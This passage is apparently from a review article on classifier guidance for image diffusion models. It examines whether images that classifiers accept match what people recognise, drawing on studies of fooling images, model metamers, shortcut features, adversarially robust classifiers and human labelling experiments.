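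An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to the gradients of real classifiers too. They trained four versions of the same network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, one with ordinary training and three with an extra penalty. The "score matching" penalty aligns the logits' gradients with the density of the real images, "anti-score matching" does the opposite, and the third penalty discourages large gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret then started from random inputs and repeatedly changed them to raise a chosen logit. A separately trained classifier labelled the results.

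| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images given the intended label by the other classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The four networks' accuracies differ by less than 6 percentage points, while the success rates of their generated images range from 16% to 80%. The network trained with anti-score matching is more accurate than the one trained with score matching. However, this experiment followed the gradients of logits, so some of the difference may come from the part of those gradients that cancels in guidance. None of the generated images looked realistic, so the last column measures agreement between two classifiers rather than recognition by people.

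### Reading a classifier from guided images

A classifier may rely on different features from the ones people use. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that a stronger bias towards shape makes them more accurate and more robust. A classifier with a texture bias might recognise a koala mainly by its fur. Kawar and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, which found that ordinary classifiers can rely on many features that are only weakly correlated with the label. Raising such a classifier's score can change an image in ways that people can't see or that mean nothing to them.

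Images generated from a classifier can show how its idea of a class differs from a person's. In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google used an image classifier to generate pictures of dumbbells, and the dumbbells had arms attached. Presumably the training photographs often showed somebody lifting them. An arm therefore helps predict the label "dumbbell", even though people don't consider it part of the object.

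*DiG-IN*, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, does this systematically with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The method uses a deterministic sampler, so the starting noise and the text inputs completely determine the finished image. It generates an image from a prompt such as "a photograph of a koala", runs the classifier on it, and traces the gradient of the classifier's output back through every sampling step. It then adjusts the starting noise and the numerical form of the text inputs, and repeats the process. The classifier receives only finished images, so almost any image classifier will work, whereas Dhariwal and Nichol's method needs one that can handle noisy drafts. To keep invisible pixel patterns from dominating the gradient, the method averages it over several randomly cropped and slightly noisy copies of the image.

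One way to compare two classifiers $f$ and $g$ is to search for realistic images that maximise $p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$, so that $f$ confidently assigns them to the class and $g$ does not. In one comparison, $f$ was an adversarially robust classifier and $g$ was an ordinary one with the same architecture. For one picture of a koala, optimisation raised the robust classifier's probability from 0.79 to 0.86 and lowered the ordinary one's from 0.96 to 0.00. The koala kept its shape but lost most of its texture and looked like a smooth cartoon. Cabbages and brown bears changed in the same way.

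This fits the earlier reports that ordinary classifiers depend on texture and robust ones on shape. Augustin and colleagues judge that the cartoon animals still belong to their classes. If they are right, the ordinary classifier's concept of a koala leaves out pictures that people would accept. But they don't report asking people to name these pictures without a hint. The pictures also come from an optimiser that searches for extreme disagreement, so they don't show how often the two classifiers disagree on ordinary photographs.

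CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet labels ("zero-shot" classification) by picking the class name that best matches the picture. Augustin and colleagues compared it with ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and found several CLIP mistakes that seem to come from the wording of the class names. CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a metal spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". It also classified pictures of outer space with the words "space bar" written across them as "space bar".

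CLIP makes the same mistakes on some real photographs, which were found by searching LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, with phrases such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table". CLIP gave two of these photographs "wooden spoon" probabilities of 0.94 and 0.99, while ConvNeXt gave them only 0.00 and 0.07. The searches for bridges and spoons turned up many such photographs, but the search for "a bar in space" turned up few. ConvNeXt also gave some photographs of real waffles a high probability of "waffle iron", probably because ImageNet's photographs of waffle irons often include waffles.

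These photographs confirm that the errors aren't just artefacts of Stable Diffusion. They don't show how common the errors are, because the researchers searched for pictures that matched the errors, and the search tool itself uses CLIP. ImageNet's validation set provides better evidence of frequency. CLIP labels 14% of its viaducts, about seven of 50 photographs, as steel arch bridges.

Two classifiers trained on the same labelled photographs can also learn different concepts, so "the classifier's concept" depends on which classifier guides the generative model. Augustin and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with a vision transformer, which has a different architecture, and produced pictures of empty wine glasses that ConvNeXt classified as "goblet" and the transformer as "red wine". In other comparisons, only the transformer labelled a close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes as a tabby,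 and only ConvNeXt recognised colourful shower curtains.

### Finding shortcuts by changing one thing

A comparison between classifiers can miss a shortcut that both have learned. Augustin and colleagues therefore also edited real photographs and recorded how one classifier's probability changed. In a ResNet50 classifier trained on ImageNet, they started with neurons that other researchers had identified as responding to backgrounds. They edited each photograph to raise or lower one neuron's activation, while penalizing changes to the main object.

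One of these neurons responded to sand. The classifier assigned a probability of 0.93 to "fiddler crab" for a photograph of a fiddler crab on sand. Adding more sand raised this to 0.99, and removing the sand lowered it to 0.04, though the crab hardly changed. For a prairie chicken, removing the dry grass around it lowered the probability from 0.87 to 0.01. People would still recognise a fiddler crab on a plain background, so sand and dry grass are shortcut features here.

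A shortcut feature can also lead a classifier to assign a class that isn't in the picture. The researchers changed the water surface in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to increase a feature linked to "great white shark". The probability of "great white shark" rose from 0.02 to 0.29 for the fireboat and from 0.09 to 0.41 for the alligator, making it the classifier's top answer for both. The boat and the alligator were still visible, and no part of a shark had appeared. This is the same kind of failure as the empty lawns labelled "corgi". A guided generator could raise this classifier's probability for "great white shark" to some extent by drawing the right sort of water.

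Visual counterfactuals, like the altered medical scans mentioned earlier, apply the same idea to whole classes. Augustin and colleagues alter an image to raise the log-probability of a chosen new class, and penalise changes to the background. When they did this to images of stone viaducts that CLIP had classified as steel arch bridges, the shape of the arch changed most. This suggests that CLIP separates the two classes by shape and makes little use of the material.

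In a user study of DiG-IN, 30 volunteers rated counterfactuals from DiG-IN and from an older method called DVCE. The classifier had given every picture a probability of at least 0.8 for the new class. The volunteers agreed that the picture showed meaningful features of that class in 81.3% of cases for DiG-IN and 63.7% for DVCE, and found it realistic in 76.0% and 40.4% of cases, respectively. Passing the classifier's threshold therefore didn't guarantee that people would see the class. But the volunteers knew the intended class and could see four example photographs of it, so these figures don't show how many would have named it unprompted.

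### What the pictures cannot show

A picture made with a strong prior reflects what both the classifier and the generator have learned. If a guided picture of a dumbbell includes an arm, the classifier may treat arms as evidence of dumbbells, or the arm may come from the generator alone, because people usually hold the dumbbells in its training photographs. Samples from $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$ have the same ambiguity, because either factor can make a feature common. The sand experiment avoids this by starting from a real photograph and measuring how one change affects the classifier's output.

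Augustin and colleagues turned a photograph of a custard apple into one of a jackfruit, using each of four classifiers in turn as the guide. When a vision transformer was the guide, all four classifiers gave the resulting image a probability of at least 0.72 of being a jackfruit. When a classifier called EVA02 was the guide, it gave the resulting image a probability of 0.81, but the vision transformer gave that image only 0.03. The starting picture and the generator were the same in both cases, so the guiding classifier must account for the difference.

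The generator also limits which features of a classifier's behavior can show up. DiG-IN can only find mistakes on pictures that Stable Diffusion can make, so a failed search doesn't prove that a classifier is free of shortcuts. A strong prior can also hide the patterns that activate the network most. For the sand neuron, an earlier method without a strong prior reached an activation of 9.76 by producing artificial-looking patterns, while the realistic picture from DiG-IN reached only 5.74. The realistic picture is easier to interpret, and it got a probability of 0.99 for "fiddler crab" while the artificial one got 0.00. But someone who saw only the realistic picture would conclude that the neuron detects sand, without learning that an unnatural pattern activates it more strongly.

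People can also manipulate feature visualisations, which are images made to maximise a neuron or a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret's result applies directly when the target is a logit. Suppose somebody adds a function $g$ to every logit, and $g$ has a very high peak at one picture of a teapot. Maximising the "corgi" logit, or any other logit, can then lead to the teapot, although the classifier labels every image exactly as before. Maximising $\log p(y\mid x)$ avoids this trick because $g$ cancels, but it doesn't avoid the one in the bank example, where the gradient changes only in directions in which real data never vary. A strong prior gives some protection there by keeping the search close to realistic images. Anders and colleagues propose a similar remedy for heatmaps. They keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface of real data, and find that this makes the heatmaps much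 harder to manipulate.

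## Do people recognise the samples that the classifier accepts?

Whether people recognise the samples depends heavily on the prior, which the generator supplies. When researchers search for images with a high classifier score without a generator, they mostly get static and abstract patterns that nobody would recognise as an object. With a good generator, the samples usually look like something, but people may disagree with the classifier about what it is. Only some of the researchers who report on this showed the images to anyone outside their team.

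### Searching without a generator

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier labels with near certainty, without using a model of what real images look like. Their main classifier was AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet. The search imitated evolution by storing the highest-scoring image found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. It then repeatedly picked one of these images, changed it at random and ran the classifier on the result. If the new image scored higher than the stored one for any class, it replaced it.

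In the simplest version, each pixel changed independently, so the images looked like static. For each digit from 0 to 9, fewer than 50 generations produced static that a classifier of handwritten digits labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder, with a median confidence across the classes of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although confidence reached 99% or more for 45 of them.

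In another version, a small network drew the image by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour, and the search randomly changed that network. Such networks produce symmetric and repeating patterns, which is a very weak prior. Median confidence rose to 88.1% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for real photographs, but the patterns were mostly unrecognisable. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used the same kind of network to evolve recognisable objects by choosing which pictures to keep. So the method could draw recognisable things, but selecting by the classifier's score didn't find them.

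The patterns were not arbitrary, though. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that set a class apart from the others, and can leave out everything else that a typical member has. When they deleted some copies of a repeated feature, the classifier's confidence often fell a little, so extra copies had counted as extra evidence. A search for corgis might therefore end with a wallpaper of corgi ears. (It might also fail, because dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fake. One explanation they offer is that ImageNet has so many breeds that an image scoring highly for one breed tends to score for its neighbours too.)

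Nguyen and colleagues relied on their own judgment that people wouldn't recognise these "fooling images", and report no test with viewers. Their judgment is hard to doubt for the images of static, but less clear for some of the patterns, such as those classified as a bagel and a computer keyboard, which they say resemble their class once you know the label.

Two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights, agreed on the top label for about 64% of the fooling images evolved on either one. Both were more than 99% confident in that label for only 6% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on the top label for about 20%. A second classifier can therefore expose many fooling images, but it works much better if its architecture differs from the first's.

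Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model of $p(x)$ might help, because it would assign a low probability to static, which would be a reason to discount the classifier's confidence. They added that the generative models of 2014 couldn't handle ImageNet. Classifier guidance now combines a generative model with a classifier in roughly the way they suggested.

### Images that a network can't tell from a photograph

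Fooling images are made by pushing a score to an extreme, so they may be poor evidence about images with ordinary scores. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports a test with human participants that avoids this problem.

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to an observer, such as two different mixtures of light that people see as one colour. A model metamer is the equivalent for a neural network. To make one, Feather and colleagues ran a photograph through the network and recorded the activations at a chosen layer. They then started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations there. The later layers depend only on those activations, so the network's final answer stays the same. A metamer of a dog photograph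 therefore gets about the same score for "dog" as the photograph, with no attempt to raise that score.

Participants saw either a photograph or a metamer and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what it showed, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In one experiment, 22 people judged metamers from five standard ImageNet networks, and in another, 21 people judged metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. People recognised fewer metamers as the matched layer got later, and their accuracy was close to guessing for the networks' last layers. Their wrong answers showed no detectable pattern, and many of the late-layer metamers look like noise. The networks classified the same images as successfully as the original photographs.

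The texture bias described earlier doesn't seem to explain why people struggle to recognise metamers. Two networks trained on images with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, had metamers that were just as hard to recognise. When Feather and colleagues added a crude prior that penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, people recognised more of the metamers from AlexNet, but still far fewer than real photographs. Metamers from adversarially robust classifiers were easier to recognise than these, but the ones from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 such classifiers, the more robust ones didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers.

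These results show that a network treats many noise images as equivalent to a dog photograph. But a guided diffusion model would almost never generate such images, so its samples could be far more recognisable than the metamers.

### A generator, and two classifiers that disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images using a version of BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of random numbers and a class label into a picture in one step. They changed only these inputs, so every candidate was a picture BigGAN could produce. They also kept the random numbers within about the range BigGAN was trained on.

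The classifiers were four adversarially robust ImageNet networks. For each pair, the search looked for an image that one network would label as, say, a lion while the other labelled it as a race car. It minimised

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two networks' probabilities and $A$ and $B$ are the two classes. This sum is close to zero only when both networks are confident in their different answers. The researchers used eight classes, including golden retrievers, garbage trucks and tailed frogs, and selected 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 168 images each, which gave ten judgments per image.

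Participants largely agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each classifier predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

The second result is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. On each image, one network in the pair favours $A$ and the other favours $B$, so exactly one matches whichever label a person picks. Average agreement across the four networks must therefore be about 50%, however good or bad they are. It is informative, though, that none of the four did noticeably better than the others. Since people mostly agreed on what an image showed, on most of the images one of the two robust networks must have favoured the wrong label.

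Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images, which avoids this problem. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So the classifiers did better than chance but clearly worse than another person would. The images are deliberately difficult, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary guided samples.

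In 2020, Tal Golan and colleagues changed pixels directly to find images on which two classifiers disagreed, using digits and small photographs. Reznik and colleagues report that when both classifiers were robust, people often couldn't recognise the resulting images. With BigGAN as a prior, the images don't always look natural, but people give consistent answers about them. However, participants had to choose one of two labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have named the class without being shown the labels.

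### Classifier guidance with a diffusion model

Dhariwal and Nichol's corgis are the best-known case with a diffusion prior. At a guidance scale of 1, their samples didn't look like the intended class, although the classifier gave it a probability of about 50%. A larger scale fixed the mismatch. The FID values they give for the corgi pictures at scales 1 and 10 match their results for ImageNet as a whole, so they don't measure how much the pictures look like corgis.

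Their other scores for a generator trained without labels support what they saw:

| Guidance scale | IS | Precision | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 39.7 | 0.61 | 26.2 |
| 1 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 33.0 |
| 10 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 12.0 |

IS is computed with an Inception network that was not used for guidance. At scale 1, IS was lower than without guidance, which suggests that the guided samples were less recognisable as anything. IS doesn't measure whether a sample shows the requested class, but the lower score is a second reason to think that the guiding classifier's figure of 50% was too high.

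Increasing the guidance scale made the samples better, even though the classifier's score was misleading at scale 1. This is probably because the classifier was wrong mainly about images it was unsure of, and a larger scale removes mistakes of that kind, as it did with the empty lawns. The weak guidance at scale 1 may also have disrupted some drafts without fully turning them into corgis.

The classifier labelled Nguyen and colleagues' static with 99% confidence, so a high score isn't trustworthy in general. A high score seems to mean much more when the image also comes from a good generator. Dhariwal and Nichol's experiment fits this view but can't confirm it, because they varied only the guidance scale, not the quality of the generator. They also judged the images by eye themselves.

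They also report no separate test of their claim that a tenfold increase in scale produced no adversarial examples. The rise in IS and precision at scale 10 is decent evidence that most samples were not adversarial, because an image made to fool one classifier would often score poorly with another network. But these metrics are averages over many samples, and they would hardly change if 1% of 50,000 samples, or 500 images, were nonsense with a high classifier score.

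Dinh, Liu and Xu reported what looks like the opposite in *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance* (NeurIPS 2023). They used Dhariwal and Nichol's type of generator and classifier guidance on 64×64 ImageNet pictures, and found samples that the classifier confidently assigned to the requested class but that had very poor features. They call this the "adversarial effect". In one example, the requested class was leopard, but the sample showed an animal without a leopard's facial features.

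Their explanation is that a classifier's probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of "leopard" lowers those of "tiger" and "panther". Guidance therefore discourages features that the three animals share, including many that a leopard needs to look like an animal at all. Their remedy lets the related classes contribute to the guidance early in sampling. They also suggest that the gradient for a single class contains noise specific to that class, which the sampler can exploit without producing anything meaningful.

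Dinh and colleagues say that a "substantial number" of samples have features people can't recognise, but they give no count and didn't ask people. Instead, they ran samples through a set of separately trained classifiers. For 256×256 pictures from a generator trained with labels, these classifiers gave the intended label 79.65% of the time on average. The paper gives no matching figure for real photographs, but ResNet50, one of the classifiers, labels only about 76% of real ImageNet photographs correctly. Disagreement on a fifth of the samples therefore doesn't show that the guided pictures are unusually deceptive. They still could be, since guided samples ought to be easier to classify than real photographs.

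Both reports can be true, because Dhariwal and Nichol describe what usually happens when the scale goes up, while Dinh and colleagues picked out failures. Neither group reports how common the failures are. Dinh and colleagues also mention samples with no discernible features of the requested class. The classifier gives these a low probability, which makes them easier to detect than failures it accepts with confidence. They think the generator has overpowered the classifier in these cases, and they leave the problem unsolved.

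### Asking people what a guided sample shows

Nobody appears to have run the no-hint naming test described earlier on ordinary classifier-guided ImageNet samples. In the closest published experiment, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*) used classifiers to guide a diffusion model to make deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits. One method required a single classifier to assign equal probability to two digits, such as 3 and 7. The other required one classifier to confidently classify the image as a 3 while a second classified it as a 7.

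For each image, participants answered the question "What number is this image?" by choosing a digit from 0 to 9. Of the 400 participants, 154 failed the attention checks. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, or roughly six per image.

Random guessing would name one of the two target digits about 20% of the time. For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers named one of them, so people generally recognised at least one target in most of the images. For the remaining fifth or so, a substantial share of viewers saw a digit that was neither target. These percentages are coarse because each image had only six answers, and one person's answer can change which group an image falls into.

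This is encouraging for guidance with a good prior, especially since the images sit near the classifiers' boundaries, where mistakes are most likely. But digits are among the simplest visual classes, and there are only ten of them. Wei and colleagues also steered the images with a "digit judgment surrogate", so the result isn't due to the classifiers alone. They repeated the work with ImageNet pictures and describe the results as consistent.

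The classifiers did much worse at predicting which images would divide people. For each image, Wei and colleagues measured how spread out the human answers were and how spread out a classifier's probabilities were. For a VGG classifier, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.08, which is almost no relationship, but it rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers.

### When the classifier and the generator aim at different classes

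A guided sample can also be a well-made picture of the wrong thing that the classifier still accepts, like the empty lawns labelled "corgi". *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical outcome when the guiding classifier isn't robust, and credits the observation to Vaeth and colleagues (2024) and Shen and colleagues (2024).

They suggest this happens because ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples very close to natural images. The generator pulls the draft towards natural images, while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest place with a high score. A good picture of something else can satisfy both if it has a few faint changes that only the classifier responds to. The corgi sampler, for example, might produce a teapot with an invisible pattern on it.

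If this is right, Dhariwal and Nichol may have avoided the problem because they trained their classifier on noisy images, which Collins and colleagues regard as a form of adversarial training. Feather and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this, because training on small random changes didn't make metamers more recognisable, while training on adversarial changes of the same size did. But the noise in diffusion training is often far larger than those random changes, so it could still have an effect.

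*NatADiff* deliberately creates images that people and the classifier should label differently. The generator aims at one class, which people are supposed to see, while the classifier's gradient steers the image towards a second. That classifier nearly always failed to predict the first class. Across nine classifiers, including some with adversarial training, more than half of the images were misclassified on average. Collins and colleagues attribute this to visible features of the second class, which many classifiers have learned to use as shortcuts. Checking the images with another classifier is therefore less informative here than it was for Nguyen and colleagues' patterns, because that classifier may have learned the same shortcut.

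It is less certain what people would see in these images. Collins and colleagues count an error whenever the classifier's label differs from the class requested from the generator, and their main experiments include no labelling by people. If an image convincingly mixes two objects, or shows the requested one poorly, some viewers might agree with the classifier's label. Collins and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that visible flaws in the images inflated the success rate for one large classifier.

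Studies in this area often have weak human checks or none. *SCOOTER* (2025), which proposes a way for people to evaluate such images, reports that many papers do not assess image quality at all and others rely on automatic measures that predict human perception poorly. Several use human raters, but according to *SCOOTER* none adequately measures whether the images pass as natural and unmodified.

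## What brings guided samples closer to what people recognise?

Most proposed remedies change either the classifier's training or how the sampler uses the classifier's gradient. Nearly all improve FID or the scores from other classifiers. Adversarial training seems to be the only one that researchers have also tested on people in any depth, with mixed results.

### Making the gradient usable on noisy drafts

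One remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images, as Dhariwal and Nichol did. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Philipp Vaeth and colleagues trained two small classifiers to label faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as female or not. One was trained only on clean photographs, and the other on photographs with every level of the generator's noise. The first classifier's accuracy fell to chance less than a quarter of the way from a clean photograph to pure noise.

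The classifier trained on clean photographs also had unstable gradients. The researchers added the same pattern of noise to a photograph at two neighbouring strengths, then divided the change in the gradient by the change in the image. This ratio was far higher for that classifier, so its guidance could point in very different directions from one step to the next. When they used it to guide the generator, these shifts pushed drafts so far off course that the generator could not correct them.

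One way round this is to show the classifier a prediction of the finished picture instead of the draft. If $\hat\epsilon$ is the generator's estimate of the noise in the draft $x_t$, the predicted clean image is

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 for a clean picture to about 0 for pure noise. This restored most of the classifier's accuracy and steadied its gradients, though not to the level of the noise-aware classifier. It also uses much more memory, because the sampler has to trace the gradient back through the generator as well as the classifier at every step.

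Vaeth and colleagues then averaged the gradients over time. Each guidance step used 99% of the previous average and 1% of the new gradient. The average starts at zero, so guidance begins weakly. With a constant gradient, it would reach 63% of full strength after 100 steps and 98% after all 400. They kept this slow start because the earliest gradients are the least reliable.

With both changes, the classifier trained on clean photographs could guide the generator. On CelebA, its best samples were closer to real photographs of the target class, measured by FID, than those from the noise-aware classifier. In a simpler dataset, each picture showed one of three kinds of sports ball on a white background. With baseball as the target, guidance raised the share of samples labelled "baseball" from 30% to 91% and lowered the FID to real pictures of baseballs from 155 to 19.

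Those percentages come from the guiding classifier, so they measure only agreement with its own concept. On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face photographs, it labelled over 99% of the guided samples as female. Vaeth and colleagues observe that guidance had slightly changed male faces towards what the classifier treats as female features. They didn't ask viewers whether those faces looked female. Steadier gradients make the classifier's concept easier to reach without bringing it closer to the human one.

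### Training the classifier on attacks

Adversarial training changes which features the classifier relies on. Kawar and colleagues combined it with noise-aware training, since an off-the-shelf adversarially robust classifier can't handle noisy drafts either. Their training loop has four steps:

1. Take a labelled photograph and add a random amount of diffusion noise.
2. Change the noisy image slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss for the true label. Do this up to seven times, keeping the total change within a Euclidean distance of 0.5.
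3. Stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.
4. Train the classifier to give the altered image its true label.

Stopping early matters because a full attack on a noisy image would overwhelm a classifier that has barely begun to learn. At first the classifier gets most images wrong without any attack, so it trains on them as they are. The attacks get stronger as it improves. Their length is limited to 0.5, which is tiny compared with the diffusion noise, since pure noise in a 128×128 colour image has a length of about 222 on the same scale. An attack this small can still do harm because, unlike the random noise, it goes in the most damaging direction.

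Write $L(x)=-\log p(y\mid x)$ for the usual loss. For a small attack of size $\varepsilon$, the worst loss that the attack can cause is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|.$$

The gradient on the right is the guidance gradient with its sign reversed. Adversarial training therefore penalises steep guidance gradients directly, which ordinary training does not. (Unlike the argument from Srinivas and Fleuret's proof, this one applies to the gradient that guidance uses.)

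The three features in the corgi example show which gradients this penalty discourages. The faint pixel pattern had a slope of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its ordinary variation changes the log-probability by about 0.05, while an attack of size 0.5 on it could change the log-probability by 2.5. Relying on the pattern therefore hurts the classifier far more under attack than it helps on real photographs. For the animal's shape, with a slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the attack changes the log-probability by 0.5 and ordinary variation changes it by 1. For the background, the figures are 0.25 and 0.5, which is the same ratio. So adversarial training should discourage the classifier from using the faint pattern, but it doesn't particularly discourage using grass as evidence of a corgi.

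In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used adversarially robust classifiers to turn horses into zebras and back, but some of the classifiers relied on backgrounds instead of the animals. The researchers suggest training on richer datasets, where the background alone wouldn't separate the classes.

The penalty also misses very fine ripples in the classifier's output, like those Sahu and colleagues constructed. Even a steep ripple barely changes the worst loss within the attack's reach if its height is tiny, so the approximation above no longer holds. Experiments are needed to show whether robust classifiers have better gradients in practice.

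Santurkar and colleagues' main experiment is encouraging because it used no separate generator. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the photographs of each ImageNet class, drew a blurry starting image from it, and repeatedly changed that image to raise the classifier's score for the class. An ordinary classifier would have produced something close to Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, but their robust classifier produced images that look like dogs, birds and other classes. It was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, which is more evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a classifier's gradients are.

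These pictures scored better than BigGAN's on IS (259 against 233) but worse on FID (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are "essentially adversarial examples", which often transfer from one network to another. The Inception network that computes IS therefore labels them confidently, even though they don't match the distribution of real photographs. Santurkar and colleagues call the pictures realistic, but that is their own judgment.

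### What robust guidance improves

Kawar and colleagues put their robust classifier into Dhariwal and Nichol's sampler and generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures at 128×128 pixels:

| | No guidance | Ordinary noise-aware classifier | Adversarially robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Guidance with the ordinary classifier accounts for nearly all of the improvement in FID, and switching to the robust classifier lowers FID by only another 0.12. The two classifiers differed even less on CIFAR-10, where the best FIDs were 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 without guidance.

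The table shows each classifier at the guidance scale that gave it the best FID, which was 0.5 for the ordinary one and 1 for the robust one. A larger scale usually raises precision and lowers recall, so the table mixes the effect of the classifier with that of the scale. When both ran at a scale of 1, the robust classifier did slightly better on precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53). At 0.5, the two were almost identical. The generator had also been trained with class labels, so it could produce the requested class without guidance. Guiding a generator trained without labels would be a harder test of whether the robust classifier's concept is closer to the human one.

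A better FID doesn't settle that question anyway, since adversarial training can improve FID even when the classifier has learned nothing about object classes. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues (2026) worked with a flow model, a generator that carries noise to a picture along a learned path. They ran it backwards from real photographs to find the paths that lead to them. They then trained a classifier to distinguish intermediate drafts on those paths from the drafts the model makes when it starts from noise, and used the classifier's gradient to steer new drafts towards the paths that lead to photographs.

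On CIFAR-10, nudges at five of the steps lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable and extra nudges helped inconsistently. A network trained to denoise drafts did slightly better than the classifier, reaching 3.37, and needed one network evaluation per correction instead of two. Adversarial training helped here by making the gradient steadier, which could also explain part of the gain in Kawar and colleagues' experiment.

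Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare the two classifiers' results. For each of 200 randomly chosen classes, they generated a pair of pictures from the same starting noise, one guided by each classifier. Viewers saw the two pictures in random order with the name of the class, and answered the question "Which image is more realistic, and more aligned to the description?" They could choose left, right or "same". Each pair got 19 to 36 answers, 5,018 in total. Of these, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one and 27.2% were "same". Excluding the "same" answers, the robust classifier got about 55%.

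Kawar and colleagues also counted how many pairs each classifier won, using different thresholds for a win:

| Share of side-choosing viewers needed to win | Robust wins | Ordinary wins | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 61.5% | 31.5% | 7.0% |
| Over 70% | 35.0% | 13.5% | 51.5% |
| Over 80% | 21.5% | 8.5% | 70.0% |

Kawar and colleagues report that viewers preferred the robust classifier's pictures by a statistically significant margin, but the reason is less clear. The question combined realism with fit to the description, so a viewer who recognised a hen in both pictures could have chosen the sharper one. Viewers also knew the class in advance. The robust classifier ran at twice the scale, so some of the preference may come from stronger guidance. Where the ordinary classifier did better, Kawar and colleagues mostly noticed differences in lighting, saturation and focus, which have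 little to do with recognising the class.

### Do robust gradients match human perception?

A classifier has perceptually aligned gradients if changing an image to raise the classifier's score for "dog" adds features that people associate with dogs. Kawar and colleagues credit Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues with discovering this effect in robust classifiers in 2019. They also cite a 2019 study by Simran Kaur and colleagues in which training with random noise produced a weaker version of the effect. An ordinary noise-aware classifier may therefore already have some of this alignment.

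Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran the most direct test on people that bears on guidance, reported in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They took photographs of animals in nine categories, such as dogs, frogs and crabs, and used a classifier's gradients to change each one towards another category. They limited the total change to each photograph's 150,528 pixel values to a Euclidean distance of 30, a range in which people had seemed insensitive to changes. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories, without being told which one it had been changed towards.

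When a suitably trained robust classifier guided the changes to an image, people chose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes guided by an ordinary classifier didn't steer people towards the target. Neither did blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on how much the image could change. So following the robust classifier's gradients was an efficient way to make one animal look like another to people, without a generator to keep the picture realistic.

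The match was incomplete, since it took a change about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as a second robust network's. A classifier trained against attacks of size 3 matched people better than one trained against attacks of size 1, but training against attacks of size 10 brought no further improvement. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random static instead of photographs, people chose the target from nine options 70% of the time. However, the pictures for some categories often weren't convincing, and a person could choose "crab" simply because none of the other options fit.

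Gaziv and colleagues' result can be reconciled with the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, in which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed about pictures that most people labelled consistently. Gaziv and colleagues used one classifier to move images towards a class and checked whether people saw that class too, while Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which two classifiers disagree. They also point out that images can carry over from a classifier to people even if the two correspond only partly and draw the boundaries between categories in different places.

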